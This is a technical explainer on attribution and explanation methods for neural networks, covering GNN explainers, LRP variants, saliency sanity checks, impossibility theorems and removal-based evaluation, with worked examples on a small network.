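Keeping only A gives the highest probability, so GNNExplainer drops B. Gradient descent reaches the same result. With both weights at 1/2, the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Raising A's weight reduces the cross-entropy at a rate of 3·(1 − 0.73) = 0.81, while raising B's weight increases it at a rate of 0.27. A's weight therefore rises to 1 and B's falls to 0. The network is more confident on the resulting subgraph than on the original graph, which can also happen with the best preservation masks for images.

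The other methods give different scores. A third neighbour, C, which sends 0 and so does not affect the logit, makes the differences clearer:

| Method | A sends 3 | B sends −1 | C sends 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Occlusion of the edge | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the edge weight | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared gradient of the message | 1 | 1 | 1 |

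The logit changes by 1 whenever any of the three messages changes by 1, so the squared gradient is the same for all three. GNNExplainer gives B and C the same score, although B counts against the prediction and C has no effect, because the cross-entropy removes B and the size penalty removes C.

The size penalty can also remove weak supporting evidence. Suppose C sends 0.1 and α is 0.01. Once A's weight has reached 1 and B's has reached 0, raising C's weight reduces the cross-entropy at a rate of at most 0.005 but increases the penalty at a rate of 0.01. Without the entropy penalty, C's weight falls to 0. An edge missing from the explanation may have opposed the prediction, had no effect, or supported it too weakly to outweigh the penalty.

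He and colleagues proved that, for any GNN with one linear layer, the mutual information is highest when the subgraph keeps exactly the neighbours with positive contributions. They tested this on a network that predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's weights were almost identical to those from a simple rule that assigns 1 to every edge with a clearly positive gradient and 0 to the rest. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means the scores are proportional.

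They also recovered the negative evidence in a two-class network by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target. In the example, this run keeps B and drops A. Subtracting its weights from the original ones gives 1 for A and −1 for B. This separates evidence for and against, but still does not show that A's message is three times as large as B's.

In deeper networks, the effect of one edge can depend on the others. He and colleagues show that an edge's best weight is 1 if raising the weight increases the logit at every value from 0 to 1, and 0 if raising it always decreases the logit. In their experiments, the gradient rarely changed sign over this range in node classification, but it did so for almost all edges in graph classification. On a four-layer network that classified nodes, the similarity between GNNExplainer and the simple rule was 0.85. A single gradient therefore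 provides much of what GNNExplainer finds in 100 optimisation steps, and it also keeps the size of each edge's effect.

### PGExplainer and SubgraphX

GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trains one small network to produce masks for many predictions. For each edge, this network takes the GNN's vectors for the two nodes the edge links, plus the target node's vector when explaining a prediction about a node, and outputs the probability of keeping the edge. Not counting training time, PGExplainer explained new predictions up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. It has the same mutual-information objective and therefore the same preference for evidence that supports the prediction. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*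 (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs rather than single edges. According to Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising candidates, and scores subgraphs with Shapley values. SubgraphX can detect that two edges matter only together, but it has to approximate the Shapley values.

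### Saliency and LRP on an infection graph

Baldassarre and Azizpour applied three methods developed for ordinary networks to GNNs: sensitivity analysis (the squared gradient), guided backpropagation, and LRP with the epsilon rule. They first used an artificial infection problem whose rules they knew. Each node is a person who is sick or healthy, and possibly immune. Each edge is a physical or virtual contact from one person to another. A sick person infects every non-immune person they have physical contact with. The GNN had to predict who would be sick after one step.

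Each edge in this problem has a feature that records whether it is virtual, so all three methods can score the edges. The researchers encoded yes and no as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Otherwise LRP would give no relevance to "not virtual" or "not immune", because a feature with the value zero contributes nothing to the sum that LRP divides.

For a healthy person who caught the infection from a neighbour, the methods highlighted different things:

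- **Sensitivity analysis** gave the most relevance to the infected person. If this person had been sicker at the start, the network's output would have been higher.
- **Guided backpropagation** highlighted the sick neighbour, but gave the edge between them very little relevance.
- **LRP** gave positive scores to the neighbour's sickness and the physical contact, and a negative score to the person's initial health.

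Baldassarre and Azizpour found LRP the most natural because it resembled a human account of cause and effect. That is a judgement of plausibility, and the sensitivity scores correctly measure something different. But one case in their paper shows a more serious fault in guided backpropagation. The network correctly predicted that an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours would stay healthy. Under the rule of the problem, immunity was the only reason this person stayed healthy. Sensitivity analysis and LRP both highlighted the immunity, but guided backpropagation ignored it because its gradient was negative.

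The way a GNN combines messages also affects the explanation. In max pooling, a node keeps only the largest value among its incoming messages. When a person had two sick neighbours, all three methods highlighted only one, because no gradient or relevance flows back to the message max pooling discarded. The explanation correctly identifies the message the network used, but it is misleading about what would happen without that neighbour, since the other's message could take its place. Occlusion has the opposite problem and may give both neighbours a score of zero, as it does with other redundant inputs.

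With sum pooling, the explanations included both sick neighbours. But the network made a wrong prediction for the immune person with many sick neighbours, probably because the small contributions added up. Choosing a network that is easier to explain can therefore lead to worse predictions. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest keeping max pooling and sharing the relevance among all the messages that would have led to a similar prediction if the network had selected them. An existing approximation for LRP spreads the relevance over all the messages, but when there are many neighbours, unimportant messages can receive too much of it.

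Their other task was to predict how well organic molecules dissolve in water, using a dataset of about 1,000 molecules. They published only LRP explanations for this task, so the task does not provide a comparison of the methods. LRP gave positive scores to OH groups, which make molecules more soluble, and negative scores to non-polar aromatic rings, which make them less soluble. In one molecule, the researchers altered or removed the oxygen atoms that LRP had scored highly, and the predicted solubility fell. They had to choose each change by hand, because removing an arbitrary atom can leave an invalid molecule.

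### GNN-LRP and walks through the graph

Schnake and colleagues developed GNN-LRP to show how information travels through the graph. It scores walks, which are sequences of nodes with one node for each layer. A walk can stay at the same node from one layer to the next if the network links nodes to themselves.

For example, suppose node A starts with the value 3 and node B with −1. In each of two layers, both nodes replace their value with the sum of the two. After the first layer both have the value 2, and after the second B has the value 4, which is the output. Four walks end at B:

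| Walk | Score |
|---|---|
| A → A → B | 3 |
| A → B → B | 3 |
| B → A → B | −1 |
| B → B → B | −1 |

The scores add up to the output. Summing them by starting node gives 6 for A and −2 for B, the same as ordinary LRP on the node features. The walks also show that half of A's contribution reached B in the first layer and half in the second, and that half of B's contribution travelled to A and back.

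To score a walk, GNN-LRP starts with the relevance of the last node and goes back one layer at a time. If the walk goes from node J to node K, each neuron j in J receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (λ·hⱼ·wⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ,

where the sum runs over the neurons k in K, λ is the entry for the edge in Λ, hⱼ is the activation of j, and zₖ is the total that reaches k from all nodes. The denominator includes every node that sends a message to K, but only the share from J continues along the walk. Users can also apply the gamma rule here. With γ = 0, the method is equivalent to repeating gradient × input at each layer.

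The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a 10-node graph where every node links to itself and all the others, a seven-layer network has 10 million walks to each final node. The original method runs a separate backward pass for each walk. Schnake and colleagues suggest abandoning a walk early if its relevance becomes very small, or scoring groups of nodes first and examining only the most relevant groups in detail.

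Users often want the score of a subgraph, such as a chemical group. This score is the sum of the relevance scores of all walks that stay inside the subgraph. Xiong and colleagues calculate it in a single backward pass. At each layer, their algorithm discards the relevance that goes to nodes outside the subgraph and adds up what arrives at each node inside.

In the example, the subgraph that contains only B starts with a relevance of 4. A and B each receive 2 in the layer below, and the algorithm discards A's share. B's 2 then splits into 3 for A and −1 for B, so the score is −1, the same as for the walk B → B → B. The result is exact because the algorithm only changes the order of the additions. Walks that share their later steps no longer need separate calculations.

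For a subgraph with s nodes and a network with L layers, this reduces the computation from order sᴸ to order L·s². With five nodes and seven layers, the computation time fell from 142 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. Xiong and colleagues also added an option to count walks that leave the subgraph, with a lower weight for each step outside. This accounts for the subgraph's interactions with the rest of the graph, but the user has to choose the weight.

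Finding the most relevant walks is a different problem because it requires a maximum instead of a sum. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) solves it exactly for walks through individual neurons. A walk through nodes combines many neurons, whose contributions can reinforce or cancel each other, so the paper's faster search for these walks approximates their scores by averaging over neurons. The search method of He and colleagues keeps the full gradient matrices instead. On an infection task, it recovered the true path in 99 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the averaging method.

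Walks can show how a network combines parts of its input. Schnake and colleagues trained a GNN to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with words as nodes and grammatical relations as edges. In one sentence, the GNN took into account that "didn't" negated "like", while a simpler model that ignored the relations counted "like" as positive. The explanations also showed a bias in the GNN, which treated the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative.

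GNN-LRP has also been applied to an image classifier, treating positions in the image as nodes. The network was known to rely partly on the arm holding a dumbbell to recognise dumbbells. The walks suggested that the network detected the arm and the dumbbell separately in its middle layers and combined them near the wrist in a later block. An ordinary heatmap could highlight both objects but would not show where the network combined them.

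## Whether an explanation depends on the model: proofs and randomisation experiments

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods against this requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a heatmap for a trained network, randomised the weights of the layer nearest the output, and computed the heatmap again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

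For photographs, they used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothes. To compare two maps, they used three measures:

- **Spearman rank correlation** shows how similarly the two maps rank the pixels. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once without.
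- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches.
- **HOG correlation** compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

All three equal 1 for identical maps and were close to 0 when Adebayo and his co-authors compared a gradient map with random noise.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the randomisation progressed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps did not change at any stage. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

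A programming error exaggerated this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own runs, the maps still did not change when the last layer was random. This alone is a serious failure, because the last layer determines which class gets the highest score.

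The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on the measure. After several steps, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps. The rank correlation ignoring signs also stayed high, but with signs included it dropped to zero almost at once. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of a gradient, which also left the input's structure visible.

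They also tested whether the maps depend on what the network learned from its labels. They trained networks on shuffled labels until each network had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Its gradient maps differed greatly from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily take them for a sensible explanation.

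A gradient map can show the edges in an image even when the convolutional network is untrained. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neurons around it are active. The same neurons are active throughout a uniform area, so every pixel there gets the same gradient, but at an edge the pattern of active neurons changes and so does the gradient.

### Changing one weight

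The example network shows how a method can miss a change in the model. Suppose we change the output weight of h2 from −2 to −5. At (2, 1), the output falls from 1 to 3 − 5·1 = −2, and the scores become:

| Method | Weight −2, f = 1 | Weight −5, f = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 3) | (−4, 6) |
| LRP, basic rule | (−2, 3) | (−8, 6) |
| DeepLIFT, zero reference | (−2, 3) | (−8, 6) |
| Occlusion | (0, 3) | (−3, 6) |
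| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| LRP, positive-only rule | (2/3, 1/3) | (−4/3, −2/3) |

Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal at h2 to zero, whatever its size, so its scores stay the same. In both cases, the positive-only rule sends the whole output through h1 and splits it two to one between the inputs. Its scores change sign and double in size, but the ratio between them stays the same. After scaling for display, the two heatmaps would differ only in colour.

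### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image in a network with one convolutional layer, if all the weights are random and there are enough filters.

Consider one patch y of the image. Each filter is a random vector w, and its neuron is active at this patch if w·y is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are active and have a positive output weight. All of them lie within 90 degrees of y. Their components at right angles to y point in every direction and cancel out, while their components along y are all positive and add up. With many filters, the average is therefore

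mean of w over the active filters ≈ constant · y / ‖y‖,

which points in the direction of the patch itself. Repeating this at every position redraws the image. A different class has different output weights, so a different half of the active filters takes part, but the average is the same.

The plain gradient also includes the active filters with negative output weights, which contribute with the opposite sign. On average, they cancel the contributions of the active filters with positive weights and leave only random noise, which is the right result for a network that has learned nothing.

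The number of filters needed to recover the image depends on their size. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Recovery is much harder in a fully connected network, where each neuron receives the whole image. Even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. The sharpness of guided backpropagation maps therefore comes partly from the small filters. The deconvolutional network also recovers the image, but less accurately and only if the network being explained has max-pooling.

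The proof does not apply directly to trained networks, whose filters are not random. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the guided backpropagation map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the image. To see which layers mattered, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the layers above it random. The background faded from the map as they loaded more of the convolutional layers. Loading the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference.

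Guided backpropagation therefore depends mainly on the trained weights that detect patterns, and hardly at all on those that turn the patterns into a class. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda so that it looked the same to a person but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map remained almost the same.

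### Why positive-only LRP loses the upper layers

The positive-only rule fails for a different reason. It passes relevance down through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix of each neuron's share of the positive contributions, so the matrix has no negative entries. For a whole network, the rule multiplies all the layers' matrices together.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, it changes as follows:

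(1, 0) → (0.67, 0.33) → (0.56, 0.44) → (0.52, 0.48).

If it all starts at the second neuron, it ends at (0.48, 0.52). The two starting points have nothing in common, but after three layers the results are almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens in general. The columns of a non-negative matrix form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes the columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. With each further layer the cone shrinks, until it is a single line. The product then has rank one, which means that it can be written as cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. For any relevance v at the top, the result is

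(cγᵀ)·v = c·(γ·v).

This is always the vector c times a number. The upper layers can change only that number, so they affect only the heatmap's scale and sign. The proof requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The proof is for an infinite product of matrices, but in simulations the columns converged exponentially fast. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each filter mixes only nearby positions.

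The basic rule does not have this problem. In ReLU networks without biases it equals gradient × input, and the gradient's matrices contain both positive and negative weights, so different signals can keep different directions. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other through the negative weights. When Sixt et al. removed this exchange, DeepLIFT also converged, as they had predicted. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients avoid the problem because they use the true gradient. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP avoid it because they use only the network's outputs.

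To measure the convergence, the researchers replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different random vectors, sent both down through the network, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. They did this for 200 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Almost all the methods with modified backward rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99, with the clear exceptions of the basic rule and DeepLIFT. The alpha-beta rule with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. In the six-layer network, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, so convergence doesn't require a very deep network.

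In another experiment, they left the network intact and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. For the methods that converge, the two maps had an SSIM very close to 1. For the others, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. With the positive-only rule, VGG-16's explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical on a picture of both animals.

Using different rules at different depths helps only partly. Sixt and his co-authors combined the basic rule in the fully connected layers with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomisation changed the maps, but mostly by making certain areas stronger or weaker, while the details stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not solve the problem.

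The same weakness has appeared in newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested an LRP variant that works with non-negative weight matrices. The variant's maps were insensitive to randomising the last three layers of VGG-16, and the paper attributes this insensitivity to the non-negative matrices.

These failures may matter less in some applications. Sixt and his co-authors give the example of brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence. They also suggest that the problem went unnoticed because images in the standard collections usually show one object, so a map highlights the right object even if it doesn't depend on the class.

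### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued that researchers had relied too much on this kind of test. Binder and his co-authors Lapuschkin (who had earlier published as Bach), Montavon, Müller and Samek had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result. Their main arguments are mathematical, however, and others can check them.

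The first objection concerns SSIM. Part of its formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. If one of the maps is random noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is this factor. A method that ignored the network and returned new noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient behaves much like noise. A large change in a gradient map may therefore show that the method responds to the weights, or only that its maps are noisy.

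The second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues give three reasons:

- **Ignored features.** If the lower layers do not respond to a part of the image, no upper layer can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the smooth surface of a lake remained irrelevant, as it should.
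- **Skip connections.** In a ResNet, the input of a block also bypasses the block and joins its output. When they randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also hardly changed.
- **Large activations.** A neuron with a high activation is likely to contribute strongly to the next layer even if the weights are random. For example, take two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations ten times as high as the other. By their theorem, if the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time.

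They also compared the randomisation test with occlusion tests, which cover the highest-scoring regions and measure how far the network's output falls. In occlusion tests on three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below those last three methods.

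Binder and his co-authors accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights changes an explanation at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey also treat passing as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task.

This is a good reply to anyone who prefers the gradient because its maps change most, but a weaker defence of guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule. Nie and Sixt left the trained network intact in their experiments on different classes, so randomisation cannot explain why the maps for a cat and a dog were the same. Good results under occlusion do not show that the maps depend on the class either, because covering the edges that the convolutional layers detect would probably lower the score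 even if the map ignored the class.

### Repairs to the test

The simplest fix is to keep the signs of the scores. Binder and colleagues report that integrated gradients then passes the test, which it otherwise fails. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also omitted multiplication by the input, which had kept the outlines visible. In its experiments, DeepLIFT and all methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomisation.

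Researchers can also change the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the original experiments confused two possible causes of similar maps, the explanation method and the task. When an image shows one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. The researchers made images that contained a digit and another shape, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

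The result does not contradict Nie and colleagues. A network trained only on the shapes may learn filters that discard the digits, and guided backpropagation does depend on the filters. A stricter test would use one network that recognises both shapes and digits, and generate a separate explanation for each class.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two versions of the test that change the measurement. Smooth MPRT averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing two maps. It therefore needs no similarity measure such as SSIM and no decision about the order of the layers, two weaknesses that *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) identifies in the original test. However, it assumes that a random network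 should have a more complex explanation than a trained one. The researchers report that both versions are more reliable than the original.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) left out SSIM because of Binder's criticism and measured similarity with unsigned rank correlation and HOG correlation. After full randomisation of VGG-16, the epsilon rule's maps had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals, the highest of the methods compared. On ResNet-50, the gamma rule scored 0.254 and the epsilon rule 0.250, close to integrated gradients. These figures are far below the near-perfect similarity of methods that fail the test. Some of the remaining similarity probably comes from the input, since the epsilon rule is closely related to gradient × input and the measure ignores signs.

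### Alignment with the input

Nie's proof covers guided backpropagation and Sixt's covers positive-only LRP, but neither covers both. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proposed one explanation for both methods. They define alignment as the cosine similarity between the input and the backward signal at the input. At each layer, both methods remove terms from the backward signal that would have reduced its match with the layer's activations.

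In the example network, the gradient (−1, 3) has an alignment of 0.14 with the input (2, 1). Guided backpropagation removes the negative signal at h2 and produces (1, 1), which has an alignment of 0.95. If we change the output weight from −2 to −5, the gradient's alignment falls to −0.12, but guided backpropagation's stays at 0.95.

The theory consists of two theorems. The first extends Nie's result to all methods of this kind and to any random weights that favour no direction, not only normally distributed ones. The second covers several layers and shows that if the backward signal already matches the activations of a hidden layer, it will match the input better than a random signal would. Each layer's filtering therefore improves the match at the next, even when the weights are random. This would explain why the maps survive randomisation. It could also explain why they do well in occlusion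 tests, because high-scoring pixels activate many neurons, and covering them disrupts the network.

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16. They applied the modified rules to the top layer first, then to more and more layers, and alignment rose as they added layers. Random weights that favoured no direction worked as well as normally distributed ones, but random weights that favoured some directions worked much worse. This supports their theory over Nie's narrower version.

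They also tested Binder's explanation that large activations survive randomisation. They sent the signal back through only the weakest 10 percent of the active neurons in a layer, then through only the strongest 10 percent, and compared the maps. The maps differed in the lower layers but were almost the same in the higher layers, so large activations cannot be the whole explanation.

Their evidence against Sixt's theory is weaker. They set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that Sixt's theory would predict no change. But Sixt's theorem excludes columns of zeros and columns at right angles to each other, and zeroing so many weights could easily create both.

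Zheng and his co-authors conclude that the maps show which information from the input the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is. This goes further than their results, because alignment was highest in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the second theorem's conditions hold less well after training. In a trained network, the maps are better described as showing the information that passes through the network's filters. Some of that information may not have influenced the choice between two classes.

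### What complete and linear methods cannot show

Integrated gradients and SHAP depend on the model, but users may not be able to answer their questions about it from the scores. In a study of clinical trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The example network shows why this inference is unsafe. With the reference (1, 2), integrated gradients gives the scores (0, −2) at the input (2, 1). A user might conclude that the output does not respond to x1 and falls when x2 rises. The gradient is (−1, 3), so both conclusions are wrong.

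Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method that is both complete and linear can rule out such errors. They call a method linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

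The proof constructs two models that have the same score but behave differently near the input. A case with one feature, the input 2 and the reference 0 is enough to show the idea:

f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5).

Both functions are 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 2, f is rising and g is falling. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which model produced it.

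Bilodeau and his co-authors state the general result in terms of a statistical test. A user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising or falling. The test's sensitivity and specificity are its success rates for the two behaviours, each measured on the model where it does worst. For any test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

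sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves the same.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the reference lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores correctly show the local behaviour. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because it is not complete, and the gradient can correctly show the local behaviour if the neighbourhood is small enough.

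The theorem concerns the worst case, so the networks people train in practice might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image experiments tested single pixels, so they do not show how well the methods identify larger regions.

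The theorem also doesn't invalidate the original purpose of these methods. In the example network, the outputs at the input and the reference differ by −2, and (0, −2) is still a valid way to divide that difference between the two features. It is a mistake, however, to use these shares to predict what a small change in a feature would do.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for rankings of strongly correlated features. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features from such a group. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, so no ranking that orders every pair of features can be both faithful and stable. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

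Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend answering questions about small changes directly, by running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate how many runs this would take for a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, assuming the model's output can change no faster than its input. If changing those pixels by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent, about 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90 percent of the time. They would never report such an effect where none exists. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach works only for a specific question about a few of them.

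## Tests that remove parts of images and text

Removal tests check whether removing features with high scores changes a model's output more than removing features with low scores, as it should if the scores reflect how much each feature mattered to the output. The tests take scores that an explanation method has already produced and remove features in the order of those scores. Occlusion and other perturbation methods also remove features, but they do so to calculate the scores.

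### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues included an early test of this kind, called pixel flipping, in their 2015 paper on LRP. They used images of handwritten digits with pixel values between −1 and 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 swapped black and white. When they flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first, the network's score for the correct digit fell quickly, and eventually another digit scored highest. When they started with the pixels whose LRP scores were closest to zero, the network's score for the correct digit fell much more slowly.

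Some of the high-scoring pixels were outside the digit. A 3 is open on the left where an 8 is closed, and LRP gave positive scores to the empty pixels in those gaps. Flipping these pixels turned threes into eights. Bach and his co-authors concluded that comparing a heatmap with an object's outline is a poor way to judge the heatmap, because the absence of a stroke can also be evidence.

They also tested negative scores. They used LRP to find the pixels in a 3 that were the strongest evidence against an 8, then flipped those pixels. After enough flips, the network classified the digit as an 8. The same procedure worked less well for turning a 4 into a 9. It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for 9 rose only moderately.

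Bach and colleagues acknowledged that digits are a favourable case, because networks and people probably rely on similar features to recognise them. Pixels in photographs also have no natural opposite. A grey box can hide a flower, but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs by replacing blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours. They replaced the 100 highest-scoring blocks one after another, which covered 15.7 percent of the image, and calculated the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

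AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L.

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is 100. A high AOPC means the score falls early and steeply. Samek and his co-authors averaged it over 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the random replacement 10 times.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by the deconvolutional network and then the gradient. On one collection of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random order. The classifier was trained on a different collection, and the researchers suspect that this made its gradients unreliable. They also expected the gradient to do badly in general, because it measures the effect of small changes, while the test destroys whole blocks.

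All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, but they did not tune its settings for the test. The deconvolutional network's strong result is a bigger reason for caution. Its maps hardly depend on the class, so the result does not show that they explain the choice of class. The same is true of guided backpropagation's good result in the occlusion tests of Binder and colleagues.

### Five common measures

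Later tests differ in which features they remove and what they compare. In the table, s is the model's score for the class it predicted, usually a probability, and R is a set of high-scoring features.

| Measure | What it calculates | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Average of s as the highest-scoring features disappear one by one | Low |
| Insertion | Average of s as the highest-scoring features return to a blurred or empty input | High |
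| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | High |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(R alone) | Low |
| Infidelity | Average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over changes I | Low |

Deletion is AOPC with the scale reversed, so lower scores are better, apart from details such as how many features the test removes. DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text in 2020, averaging each over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence falls when these words are removed, and low sufficiency means that its confidence stays high when only these words are kept.

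These four measures use only the order of the scores or the set of top-scoring features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses the scores' sizes. It uses the scores φ to predict how much subtracting a perturbation I from the input will lower the output, and averages the squared error of that prediction.

In the example network, setting x1 to zero leaves the output unchanged, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3. The corresponding changes I are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient, (−1, 3), predicts falls of −2 and 3, so its squared errors are 4 and 0, and its infidelity is their mean, 2. Guided backpropagation, (1, 1), predicts falls of 2 and 1, so both squared errors are 4 and its infidelity is 4. Its scores have no defined unit, but multiplying them by the best constant, 0.6, only reduces the infidelity to 3.6.

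When a method's scores are contributions rather than rates of change, we can compare each score directly with the fall in the output. The Shapley values, (−1, 2), have an infidelity of 1. Occlusion, (0, 3), has an infidelity of 0 because its scores are the same measurements that the test makes. If the test also removed both inputs together, occlusion would predict a fall of 3, while the Shapley values would correctly predict a fall of 1.

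### How the replacement value changes the answer

With zero as the replacement value, removing x2 lowers the output of the example network and removing x1 alone does not, so a deletion test favours explanations that rank x2 first. If the replacement value is 3, removing x1 gives f(3, 1) = 0 and removing x2 gives f(2, 3) = 5. Now the better order starts with x1:

| Replacement value | x1 removed first | x2 removed first | Better order |
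|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 → 1 → 0 | 1 → −2 → 0 | x2, x1 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 → 6 | 1 → 5 → 6 | x1, x2 |

Both rows use the same network. Like integrated gradients, the test depends on a reference, so it can favour methods that use a similar one.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues measured this effect on real classifiers in *Back to the Baseline* (2024). They applied more than 15 explanation methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and repeated the deletion test with 11 replacement values, including zero, the average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value on ResNet50 and was also unstable on a vision transformer.

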